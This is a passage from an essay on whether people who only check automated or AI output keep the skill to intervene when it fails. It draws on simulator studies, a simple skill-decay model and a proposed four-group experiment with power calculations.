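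Rehearsals may work better if trainees don't know what is coming. In a small 2018 simulator study, Landman and colleagues gave some pilots varied, unpredictable problems to practise and others a more predictable course. In a surprise test afterwards, the first group was better at applying what they had learned. This fits with the trouble Casner's eighteen pilots had when familiar emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

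A useful rehearsal for the junior engineer might be an afternoon in which a colleague secretly breaks part of a practice copy of the service. She would have to notice the problem, find the cause and restore the service, without knowing whether the colleague had broken anything yet. If the colleague told her to expect a database failure at two o'clock, she would get little practice at detecting and diagnosing problems.

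### What about faults nobody has foreseen?

Bainbridge recommended simulators but pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and that even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system will behave. She concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses.

The American rules reflect the same limit. According to eCFR, a reactor simulator must respond realistically to normal operation and to accidents, but only to the conditions it "has been designed to respond" to. NRC staff worry about "negative training", in which operators learn responses from an inaccurate simulator that would be wrong at the real plant. The NRC also considers cases where a new computer model of an accident behaves differently from the old one and there are no real plant data to check them against. If the old model proves seriously wrong,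 the plant must find out what its operators learned from it and retrain them if necessary.

In the example of the imaginary plants A and B, engineers who relied only on records of normal operation might build a simulator of plant A when the real plant was B. Trainees who rehearsed a controller failure on it would learn that they had time to look for the cause, but at the real plant they would have to act at once. They would have formed the wrong internal model despite hands-on practice and immediate feedback. Engineers could avoid this mistake by testing the real plant with different controller settings, or by working out its behaviour from the physics of its equipment.

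Someone who favours rehearsal could reply that people can deal with a fault's effects without having seen that fault before. Much of the American list describes what the plant has lost, such as feedwater, cooling or electrical power, rather than the cause. An operator who has practised running the plant without normal power can use that experience whether a storm, a fire or a software error cut the supply. Amazon's engineers could likewise have rehearsed the loss of their database's addresses without foreseeing the unlucky timing that deleted them.

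This answer works well when a familiar effect has a new cause, but less well when several effects combine or the recovery itself causes trouble. For example, a practice copy with a few dozen servers might have recovered every time without the pile-up of retries that caused Amazon's second failure.

Experiments with "new" faults don't fully test the objection either. Burkolter and colleagues tested students on faults they hadn't practised, but the students could consult a manual describing 16 faults, so these faults had been foreseen. The advantage of the course with the interruptions was also uncertain. No course led to better diagnosis overall, and the evidence that different courses suited different faults was weaker for accuracy (significant only at the 10% level) than for speed.

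Like simulator training, production work gives trainees little practice with unforeseen faults, because most working days don't include one. But its feedback comes from the real system, so small disturbances and failed attempts can correct a mistake that the trainee shares with the people who built the simulator. That is a reason to keep some hands-on work even where the simulator is excellent, though it doesn't establish how much an employer should keep.

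### How much is an hour of checking worth?

The answer depends partly on how much people learn from the checking they do the rest of the time. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, assumes that they learn nothing from it. Gan, an economist who also co-wrote the model of organisations that let practice lapse, divides work into execution, which means producing a first version of something, and evaluation, which means judging whether it is correct and fit for use. The two terms correspond closely to production and verification. In simplified form, a person's skill at evaluation changes as follows:

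skill next period = (1 − δ) × skill now + Φ(execution practice)

Here δ is the share of skill that fades each period, and Φ is a function that converts practice into new skill. Evaluation practice does not appear in the equation, so someone who has only ever evaluated would never become good at it, and a veteran who stopped producing would slowly get worse.

Gan combines this with a simple count of senior staff, whose numbers depend on how many beginners entered the occupation years earlier. If AI takes over beginners' work and companies hire fewer of them, the supply of experienced evaluators stays the same at first, because people already in training continue to move up, and then begins to fall. In one illustrative scenario, half of the eventual decline takes about 21 years from that point. An industry could therefore be relying on skills it no longer produces, as Bainbridge feared, without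 yet having a shortage of experts that would make the problem visible.

Hiring fewer beginners leads to fewer senior staff whatever the beginners learn, so a shortage of senior staff would not prove that people learn to evaluate work by doing it. Gan notes that a fall in skill per senior worker would be better evidence. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the paper's employment data end in 2025, too early to show it.

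The assumption that only execution builds skill has some support from Kessel and Wickens's experiment, where controlling the cursor made people better monitors but three days of monitoring did not. It fits less well with Osman's observers, who learned to control a system by watching it, or with the people who wrote better cover letters after reading a good one. Evaluation and execution are also hard to separate in real jobs. When four people independently rated 200 work tasks from 0 for pure evaluation to 100 for pure execution, any two of them differed by about 24 points on average. Many checkers probably do some production work without calling it that.

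A small change to the equation allows for learning from checking. The version below is an illustration with made-up numbers. It is not Gan's model, and "skill" here means the ability to intervene when a system fails, not the ability to evaluate:

skill next period = 0.9 × skill now + production + τ × checking

Production and checking are shares of a person's working time and add up to 1. The person loses a tenth of their skill each period. τ (tau) is how well an hour of checking prepares the person for a failure, compared with an hour of production. If τ is 1, the two are equally good preparation. If it is 0, checking teaches nothing useful, and if it is negative, checking does harm.

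Skill stops changing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at

skill = 10 × (production + τ × checking)

Full-time production therefore settles at 10 and full-time checking at 10τ. If τ is 0.2, someone who spends 20% of the time on production and 80% on checking settles at 10 × (0.2 + 0.16) = 3.6. Nearly half of that comes from checking, even though an hour of checking counts for only a fifth as much as an hour of production.

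The equation also shows why veterans are a poor guide to how newcomers will do. Suppose τ is 0.2 and both a veteran and a newcomer now do nothing but check:

| Periods of full-time checking | Veteran's skill | Newcomer's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The veteran and the newcomer are both heading for a skill level of 2, the veteran through deskilling and the newcomer through never-skilling. After ten periods, the veteran is still more than three times as skilled as the newcomer. A company that tested only its veterans at that point would badly overestimate how well its newcomers could take over.

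The right amount of hands-on work depends heavily on τ. Suppose a person needs a skill of 5 to intervene safely:

| Value of an hour of checking (τ) | Time a person must spend on production |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 37.5% |
| 0.4 | about 17% |
| 0.5 or more | none |

An employer who thinks τ is 0.5 when it is really 0.2 could cut production work entirely and end up with people at 2 instead of 5. The workers' daily checking might not reveal the problem.

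Simulator time can be added to the calculation in the same way. An hour of rehearsed failures could be worth more than an hour of ordinary production because it includes more of what people have to do in an emergency. If it were worth five times as much, someone who spent 5% of their time in a simulator and 95% checking would settle at 10 × (0.25 + 0.19) = 4.4. That is better than the 3.6 for someone who spends a fifth of their time on production, and probably much cheaper to achieve. But the figure of five is as much a guess as any value of τ, and it would presumably be lower for faults the simulator's designers had not foreseen.

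The equation treats skill as a single number, although checking probably helps more with detection than with correction. It also assumes that skills fade steadily, whereas Sauer and colleagues found no general decline after eight months without practice. τ is also unlikely to be the same for everyone. A veteran reading a code change may notice how it would behave under heavy load, while a newcomer sees only that the tests pass. If so, an hour of checking is least useful to newcomers who have no other way to learn.

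A regulator or employer that counts hours of checking as practice is in effect assuming a value for τ. The American reactor rule, for example, gives full credit for a quiet shift, but it also requires hands-on work before the licence and regular tests afterwards. An employer that relies on checking alone has neither safeguard if its assumption is wrong.

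## How could transfer from checking to intervention be tested?

A direct test would train newcomers only to check the machine's work, stop the machine without warning, and compare their recovery with that of people who had learned by doing the work. Kessel and Wickens ran a similar experiment in 1978, but their students only had to notice failures and had first practiced at the controls for a day. A better experiment is feasible, and other studies have already used most of its parts.

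### Four groups with equal hours

The spacecraft life-support simulation that Manzey and colleagues used would suit the purpose. A fault takes minutes to play out, and nobody gets hurt. All of their students began by learning to manage faults by hand, however. A new experiment would recruit people who had never seen the simulation and assign them at random to one of four groups, for ten hours each:

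- *Production.* Trainees diagnose each fault, order the repair and keep the oxygen steady by hand until it is finished.
- *Verification.* An automated system does all of this, and trainees judge whether its diagnoses and actions are right. They never touch the controls.
- *Mix.* Trainees spend two hours on production and eight on verification.
- *No training.* People spend the ten hours on an unrelated task.

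Everyone would start with the same short introduction to the gauges and controls. Otherwise a checker might fail the test simply because he couldn't find the switch for manual control.

The experiment needs both the production group and the untrained group, because how effective checking appears may depend on which group it is compared with. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposed protocol for studying people who check claims with AI, gives a made-up example. People later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it and 60% after no practice. A researcher who compared only the first two groups would find no difference, and might miss that both scored 10 percentage points higher than the group with no practice.

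In the same number of hours, a checker may get through thirty faults while someone working by hand deals with ten. Gan and Gan make the related point that equal training hours do not guarantee equal learning. Hours are still the natural basis for the main comparison because employers pay for them, but researchers should also record how many faults each person saw. All three trained groups should meet the same kinds of faults and be told the right answer after each one. If only the production group got feedback, the feedback could explain its success.

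### Making sure that the checkers check

If people approved everything for ten hours without checking it and then failed to recover the system, their failure would provide little evidence about whether checking prepares people to step in.

To prevent this, *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) suggests asking people a question that the AI's verdict doesn't answer. Suppose an AI system correctly reports that there isn't enough evidence that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, because the only trial was in trained athletes. A person asked for a verdict can copy the AI's without reading anything, so Trattner calls the task "copyable". Asking which change to the trial would alter the verdict, such as a different length or different participants, requires the person to examine the evidence.

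In the life-support simulation, the automated system might correctly report a blocked oxygen valve. The checker would then have to say which gauge reading would have pointed to a leak instead if it had been different. Questions like this make it hard to skip the checking, but they also provide better training than most real reviewing does. An employer who wants to know what ordinary approval teaches would need a fifth group that only approves or rejects the system's reports.

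According to Trattner's theory, a genuine check teaches the same amount whatever prompted it, so the special questions should help only by making people check more often. The theory also implies that people learn less from an assistant that seems infallible, because they stop checking it. Trattner has run computer simulations of the theory but has not yet tested it on people. In the meantime, it would be sensible to have the automated system give a wrong diagnosis now and then.

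At the end of training, the verification group would take a test with new diagnoses, some right and some wrong. Good checkers should catch most of the wrong ones without rejecting many of the right ones. Dropping people who do badly would undo the benefit of random assignment, because only the verification group would lose its weakest members. It is safer to exclude unsuitable people before training begins. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) excluded people in its second experiment based on an easy fractions test at the start. If a pilot study showed that ten hours was too short to produce good checkers, the researchers could lengthen the training for everyone.

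### One failure without warning

Participants would come back 7 to 14 days later for what they believed was another routine session. Trattner suggests this gap so that the test measures lasting knowledge. Payne (1982), in *Conducting Studies of Transfer of Learning*, a guide for the US Air Force, recommends avoiding delays between training in a simulator and training in the aircraft. But Payne wanted to find the largest benefit a simulator could deliver. An engineer's first outage may not come soon after her training, so a delayed test is more realistic.

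A few minutes into the session, the automated system would stop and a fault would appear that had not come up in training. It should be one people could work out from the gauges and a general understanding of the plant. For example, two familiar parts might interact in a new way.

Each person can be tested cleanly only once, because the first failure teaches them something and a second is no longer a surprise. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled results from 26 papers on pilots who met unexpected events, mostly in simulators. The pilots missed 48% of first events but 29% of later ones. That difference came from events outside the window, such as an aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 41% of both first and later events on the instruments, perhaps because they already expected instrument problems. A plant operator who watches a screen might therefore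 improve less after a first failure than the overall figures suggest.

A first failure also changes how people treat the machine. In Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's experiment with 88 students, reported in *Misuse of automation*, 20.4% of those whose aid had never failed accepted its first wrong diagnosis. Among students who had already seen it fail once, only 4.5% accepted a later one. The researchers kept students from guessing when the final failure would come by telling everyone that the session would last five half-hour blocks, then ending it after one block for some and four for others.

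The verification group would lose more than the others when the automated system stopped, because its members had never worked without it. Some of their trouble might come from the sudden change to the screen. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* dealt with a similar problem by giving the control group a sidebar too. This sidebar showed worked solutions that people had already seen, and it disappeared before the final test, as the other group's AI assistant did. In the life-support experiment, the production group could have a panel that showed a log of past faults and went blank when the automated system stopped.

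People might also recover badly because they had lost track of the system, even if they had the skill to repair it. Every session would therefore open with a short handover giving the current readings, recent repairs and any valves left closed. Because the handover would be routine, it wouldn't warn anyone of trouble. The failure would come soon after the handover, while everyone still had the same information, so any remaining difference between the groups would mostly reflect skill.

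Researchers would need to test the effect of surprise separately. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study in which 22 private pilots each faced two stalls and two engine failures in a simulator. A briefing before the flight warned them of one stall and one engine failure but not the others. In the life-support experiment, the researchers could warn a random half of each group that the automated system might stop that day. If checkers did badly only without the warning, they would have the skill but be unable to use it when surprised.

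### Scoring each part of the intervention

A single pass or fail would hide what checking had taught, so the researchers would keep four scores:

| Part of the intervention | What to record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Time from the start of the fault until the person reports that something is wrong |
| Diagnosis | Whether the person names the right cause, and how long that takes |
| Correction | Whether the first action helps, and how many later actions make matters worse |
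| Recovery | Time until the oxygen is back within its limits and stays there for two minutes |

Someone who never notices the fault can't diagnose it, and someone with the wrong diagnosis may never try the right remedy. If the researchers scored correction only for people who reached that stage, they would be comparing the best checkers with nearly everyone from the production group. To avoid this, an alarm could sound after one minute for anyone who hadn't noticed the fault. After three minutes, an experimenter could tell anyone who still hadn't diagnosed it what was wrong. These people would count as having failed to recover unaided, but the researchers could still see whether they could carry out the correction.

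Scores that measure only the result can also miss differences in skill. Researchers at TU Delft point out on the project page *Cybernetics of training and skill transfer* that people adapt to poor conditions, which makes such scores only moderately sensitive to weaknesses in training. They instead estimate how strongly and how quickly a person reacts by fitting a mathematical model to the person's control movements. Two trainees might keep the oxygen equally steady, one with three well-judged adjustments and the other with thirty small ones. The second trainee would probably have more trouble if another fault appeared at the same time.

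A software version of the experiment could borrow from *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a study of people doing data science with an AI agent. The agent tends to produce a model that looks about 90% accurate but is worthless, because the agent built the label from the same data the model uses to predict it. In some parts of the study, people have to fix a flawed plan or result without the agent. Everyone starts from the same flawed version, so the corrections reflect their own ability. That would be a good test of diagnosis and repair, though a failing service, unlike a flawed document, keeps changing while people work on it.

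### How much did checking help?

Suppose that the experiment produced the following average recovery times. The numbers are made up.

| Group | Recovery time | Time saved | Share of production's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 100 seconds | none | none |
| Verification | 85 seconds | 15% | 25% |
| Mix | 76 seconds | 24% | 40% |
| Production | 40 seconds | 60% | 100% |

The "time saved" column uses a standard formula that Payne calls percent transfer:

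percent transfer = 100 × (untrained time − trained time) / untrained time

For checking, this gives 100 × (100 − 85) / 100 = 15%. Ten hours of production save 60 seconds and ten hours of checking save 15, a quarter as much. That fraction is a rough estimate of τ, the value of an hour of checking compared with an hour of production.

The mixed group's 76 seconds is what we would expect if the benefits of the two kinds of practice added up. A fifth of production's benefit is 12 seconds and four-fifths of checking's benefit is another 12, which makes 24. If the mixed group had recovered in 55 seconds, a little production work might have made the checking more instructive, or the first two hours of production may teach more than later ones. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need another group with two hours of production and eight hours of something unrelated.

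Percent transfer leaves out how long the earlier training took. In the early 1970s, when fuel was becoming expensive, the aviation psychologist Stanley Roscoe proposed a measure that includes it, the *transfer effectiveness ratio*:

ratio = (manual practice needed without earlier training − manual practice needed after it) / hours of earlier training

Suppose beginners need 20 hours of manual practice to reach a set standard, but only 18 if they have already done 10 hours of checking. The ratio is (20 − 18) / 10 = 0.2, so each hour of checking replaces 12 minutes of manual practice. If saving the same two hours took 100 hours of checking, percent transfer would still be 10%, but the ratio would fall to 0.02.

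Callender argues in *Transfer and Cost Effectiveness as Guides to Simulator/Flight Training Device Use* that, because of its cost, simulator training benefits students only when this ratio is above a certain value. At a ratio of 0.2, an hour of earlier training saves money only if it costs less than a fifth as much as an hour of manual practice. Checking is unusual because trainees do useful work while they learn, so even a low ratio could be worthwhile, though the trainee in the example would still need the other 18 hours.

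To calculate the ratio, the researchers would let everyone keep practising by hand after the surprise failure, until each person could recover from three new faults in a row. This could reveal learning that didn't show in the first recovery. Suppose that checkers and untrained people both took 100 seconds to recover at first, because both were clumsy with the controls. By the fifth fault, the checkers might need 50 seconds and the others 75, because the checkers already knew what normal readings looked like and had only the controls to learn.

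An early advantage can also disappear, as it had by the second day for Kessel and Wickens's former monitors. For an engineer alone on call, the first failure matters most, because she won't get to practise on several outages beforehand. A company planning its training would care more about later failures, because if checkers learn quickly once they have the controls, a short practical course might be enough to prepare them.

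### How many people would it take?

The experiment would need many people because each person gives only one clean result. The table shows how many each group would need for an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. The sample sizes for recovery time are based on a guessed standard deviation of 30 seconds within each group.

| What the researchers want to show | People per group |
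|---|---|
| 80% of one group recover, compared with 50% of another | 39 |
| 57.5% of one group recover, compared with 50% of another | 693 |
| One group recovers in 85 seconds, compared with 100 for another | 64 |
| Checking changes recovery time by less than 5 seconds either way | 617 |

If 80% of the production group and 50% of the untrained group recovered, 39 people in each would usually be enough to detect the benefit of production work. But if checking gave a quarter of that benefit, 57.5% of the checkers would recover, and it would take 693 people per group to detect the difference between them and the untrained group. An experiment with 39 people per group would therefore probably show a significant effect of production work but not of checking, even though checking had helped.

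Measuring time instead of success or failure makes the task much easier, as the third row shows. But with 64 people, the 15-second saving would still have a margin of error of about 10 seconds. An hour of checking might then be worth anywhere from 8% to 42% of an hour of production, even if the benefit of production were known exactly. If a person needs a skill of 5 to intervene safely, as assumed earlier, they would have to spend about 45% of their working time on production at the lower figure and about 14% at the higher one.

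The hardest result to establish is that checking makes no difference. Trattner stresses that a non-significant result isn't enough, and that researchers should decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. Researchers also have to recruit extra people to allow for those who don't come back for the test. If 80% return, they need 25% more than the table shows, or 80 people to end up with 64.

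Payne warns that transfer studies are easily spoiled, and that careless methods can produce inconclusive results that discourage anyone from trying again. The guide recommends piloting the whole procedure before collecting the final data, sharing the instructors evenly among the groups, and giving no instruction during the test. Even a hint such as "check the other gauge" could ruin a person's only usable result.

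### Tracking people's skill at work

A laboratory experiment can't show what happens over several years of checking. Gan and Gan propose a way for organisations to measure this in their own staff, using a standard score from signal detection theory called *d′* ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of bad items caught) − z(share of good items wrongly rejected)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.3 and 5% becomes about −1.6. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of bad code changes but rejects 30% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 1.8. A second reviewer catches 70% of bad changes and rejects 5% of good ones, which gives a d′ of 2.2. The second reviewer is better at telling good changes from bad ones, although the first catches more errors by rejecting changes more readily.

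Real errors may be too rare for such a test, so an organisation can plant known errors, which Gan and Gan call seeded errors, in work that it has already verified. The test would then measure how well people detect the kinds of error planted, but not how well they would detect others. Reviewers would take it both with and without their automated checker. The organisation should also test the checker by itself, because a falling score could reveal a malfunction that nobody had noticed.

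In Gan and Gan's example, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 with 100 bad items and 100 good ones, so the difference between the two reviewers could easily be chance. Detecting a gradual loss of skill would take many more items, longer intervals between tests, or results from many people.

Gan and Gan suggest testing whether automation causes such a loss by giving teams the checking tool at different times, in random order, so that for a while only some teams have it. Regular tests without the tool would show whether skill falls faster in the teams that already use it. Unlike the Polish colonoscopy study, this design can separate the effect of the tool from other changes over the same months. Researchers could also randomly assign some teams to extra training to see whether it makes up for the lost practice.

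The measurements would also help an organisation decide how much skill to keep in reserve. Suppose that it needs a skill level of 1 to catch enough errors without its automated checker, that people lose 10% of their skill each period, and that new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it starts with exactly 1 when the checker fails, it will have 0.9 in the next period, then 0.81 and 0.73, which is too little. To have 1 left in the fourth period, it must start with

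1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

From that level, the organisation's skill would fall to 1.235, then 1.111, then 1. The loss includes the skill of experienced people who leave. If departures raised the loss to 20% a period, the organisation would need to start with 1 / 0.8³, or about 1.95. It could start with less if trainees were already due to finish during those four periods.

All of this concerns people's ability to detect errors without help. Gan and Gan's model doesn't cover how fast people respond or whether they know the system's current state, and their tests don't include correcting a failure. A team could have an excellent d′ and still be unable to restore a service. To test intervention, an organisation would have to add a recovery exercise to each round of tests. It would also have to follow new recruits separately, since a staggered rollout among experienced teams would mainly measure deskilling.

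### Testing in real workplaces

Employers could test this by varying the order of training. Half of the trainees could start with a block of checking and the other half with a block of doing the work themselves, and everyone would face a simulated failure before switching. All of them would have had the full course by the end, which matters because employers can't ethically leave some pilots or surgeons without hands-on training.

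This would work well for control-room trainees, who already use simulators and aren't yet responsible for a plant. Airlines can't easily do the same, because cadets learn to fly by hand long before they monitor an airliner. An airline could ask a randomly chosen half of its new pilots to fly more approaches by hand when conditions are good, then compare how both halves handle an unannounced failure in their next simulator session. Pilots might refuse to take part if a poor result could cost them their licence, so the researchers would have to keep these scores separate from the official check.

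In a hospital, trainees could read a set of old scans, some starting with the AI's answer and others without it. The failure test could use a simulated patient, because nobody should switch off a working aid during a real patient's care just to test a trainee.

Software companies could probably run the test most easily. New engineers could spend their first three months either reviewing AI-written changes or writing and repairing code themselves, then swap. Before swapping, each would have to deal with a fault in a practice copy of the service, where mistakes wouldn't harm customers. Few companies hire hundreds of beginners at once, so several would have to use the same test and combine their results. The first engineers to take the test would also soon tell the others about the fault, so either everyone would have to take it on the same day or the researchers would need several equally difficult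 faults.

Any surprise test involves some deception. Participants could agree beforehand to an unannounced exercise sometime in the next two months, which is fair to them but too vague to put them on guard for a particular session. Afterwards, the researchers should explain what happened and correct any mistaken ideas. Trattner says researchers should not withhold a necessary correction just to protect the results of a later test. For example, an engineer who has learned a dangerous way to restart a database needs to know before her next shift.

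### What would each result mean?

The different accounts of how people learn predict different results:

| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Checkers detect the fault well but correct it no better than untrained people | Anderson's view that only the steps the two tasks share carry over |
| Checkers recover no faster than untrained people, however many hours they have checked | Bainbridge's view that people must act on a system to understand it |
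| Checkers recover well if they saw the automated system use varied settings, and badly if they didn't | People need to see varied actions and their effects, but somebody else can operate the controls |
| Checkers recover about as well as the production group | Careful checking is enough, as Osman's experiments on observers would suggest |
| Checkers do worse than untrained people | Checking teaches harmful habits, such as waiting for the machine to offer an answer |
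| Checkers do badly without a handover but well with one | They have the skill but have lost track of the system |

It would be hard to distinguish Anderson's view from Bainbridge's using recovery times alone, since both expect checkers to struggle with correction. A version of the test without time pressure could help. The simulation would pause when the fault appeared, and people could take as long as they liked to choose a remedy. The extra time should help many checkers find a good remedy if Anderson is right, but will make little difference if Bainbridge is.
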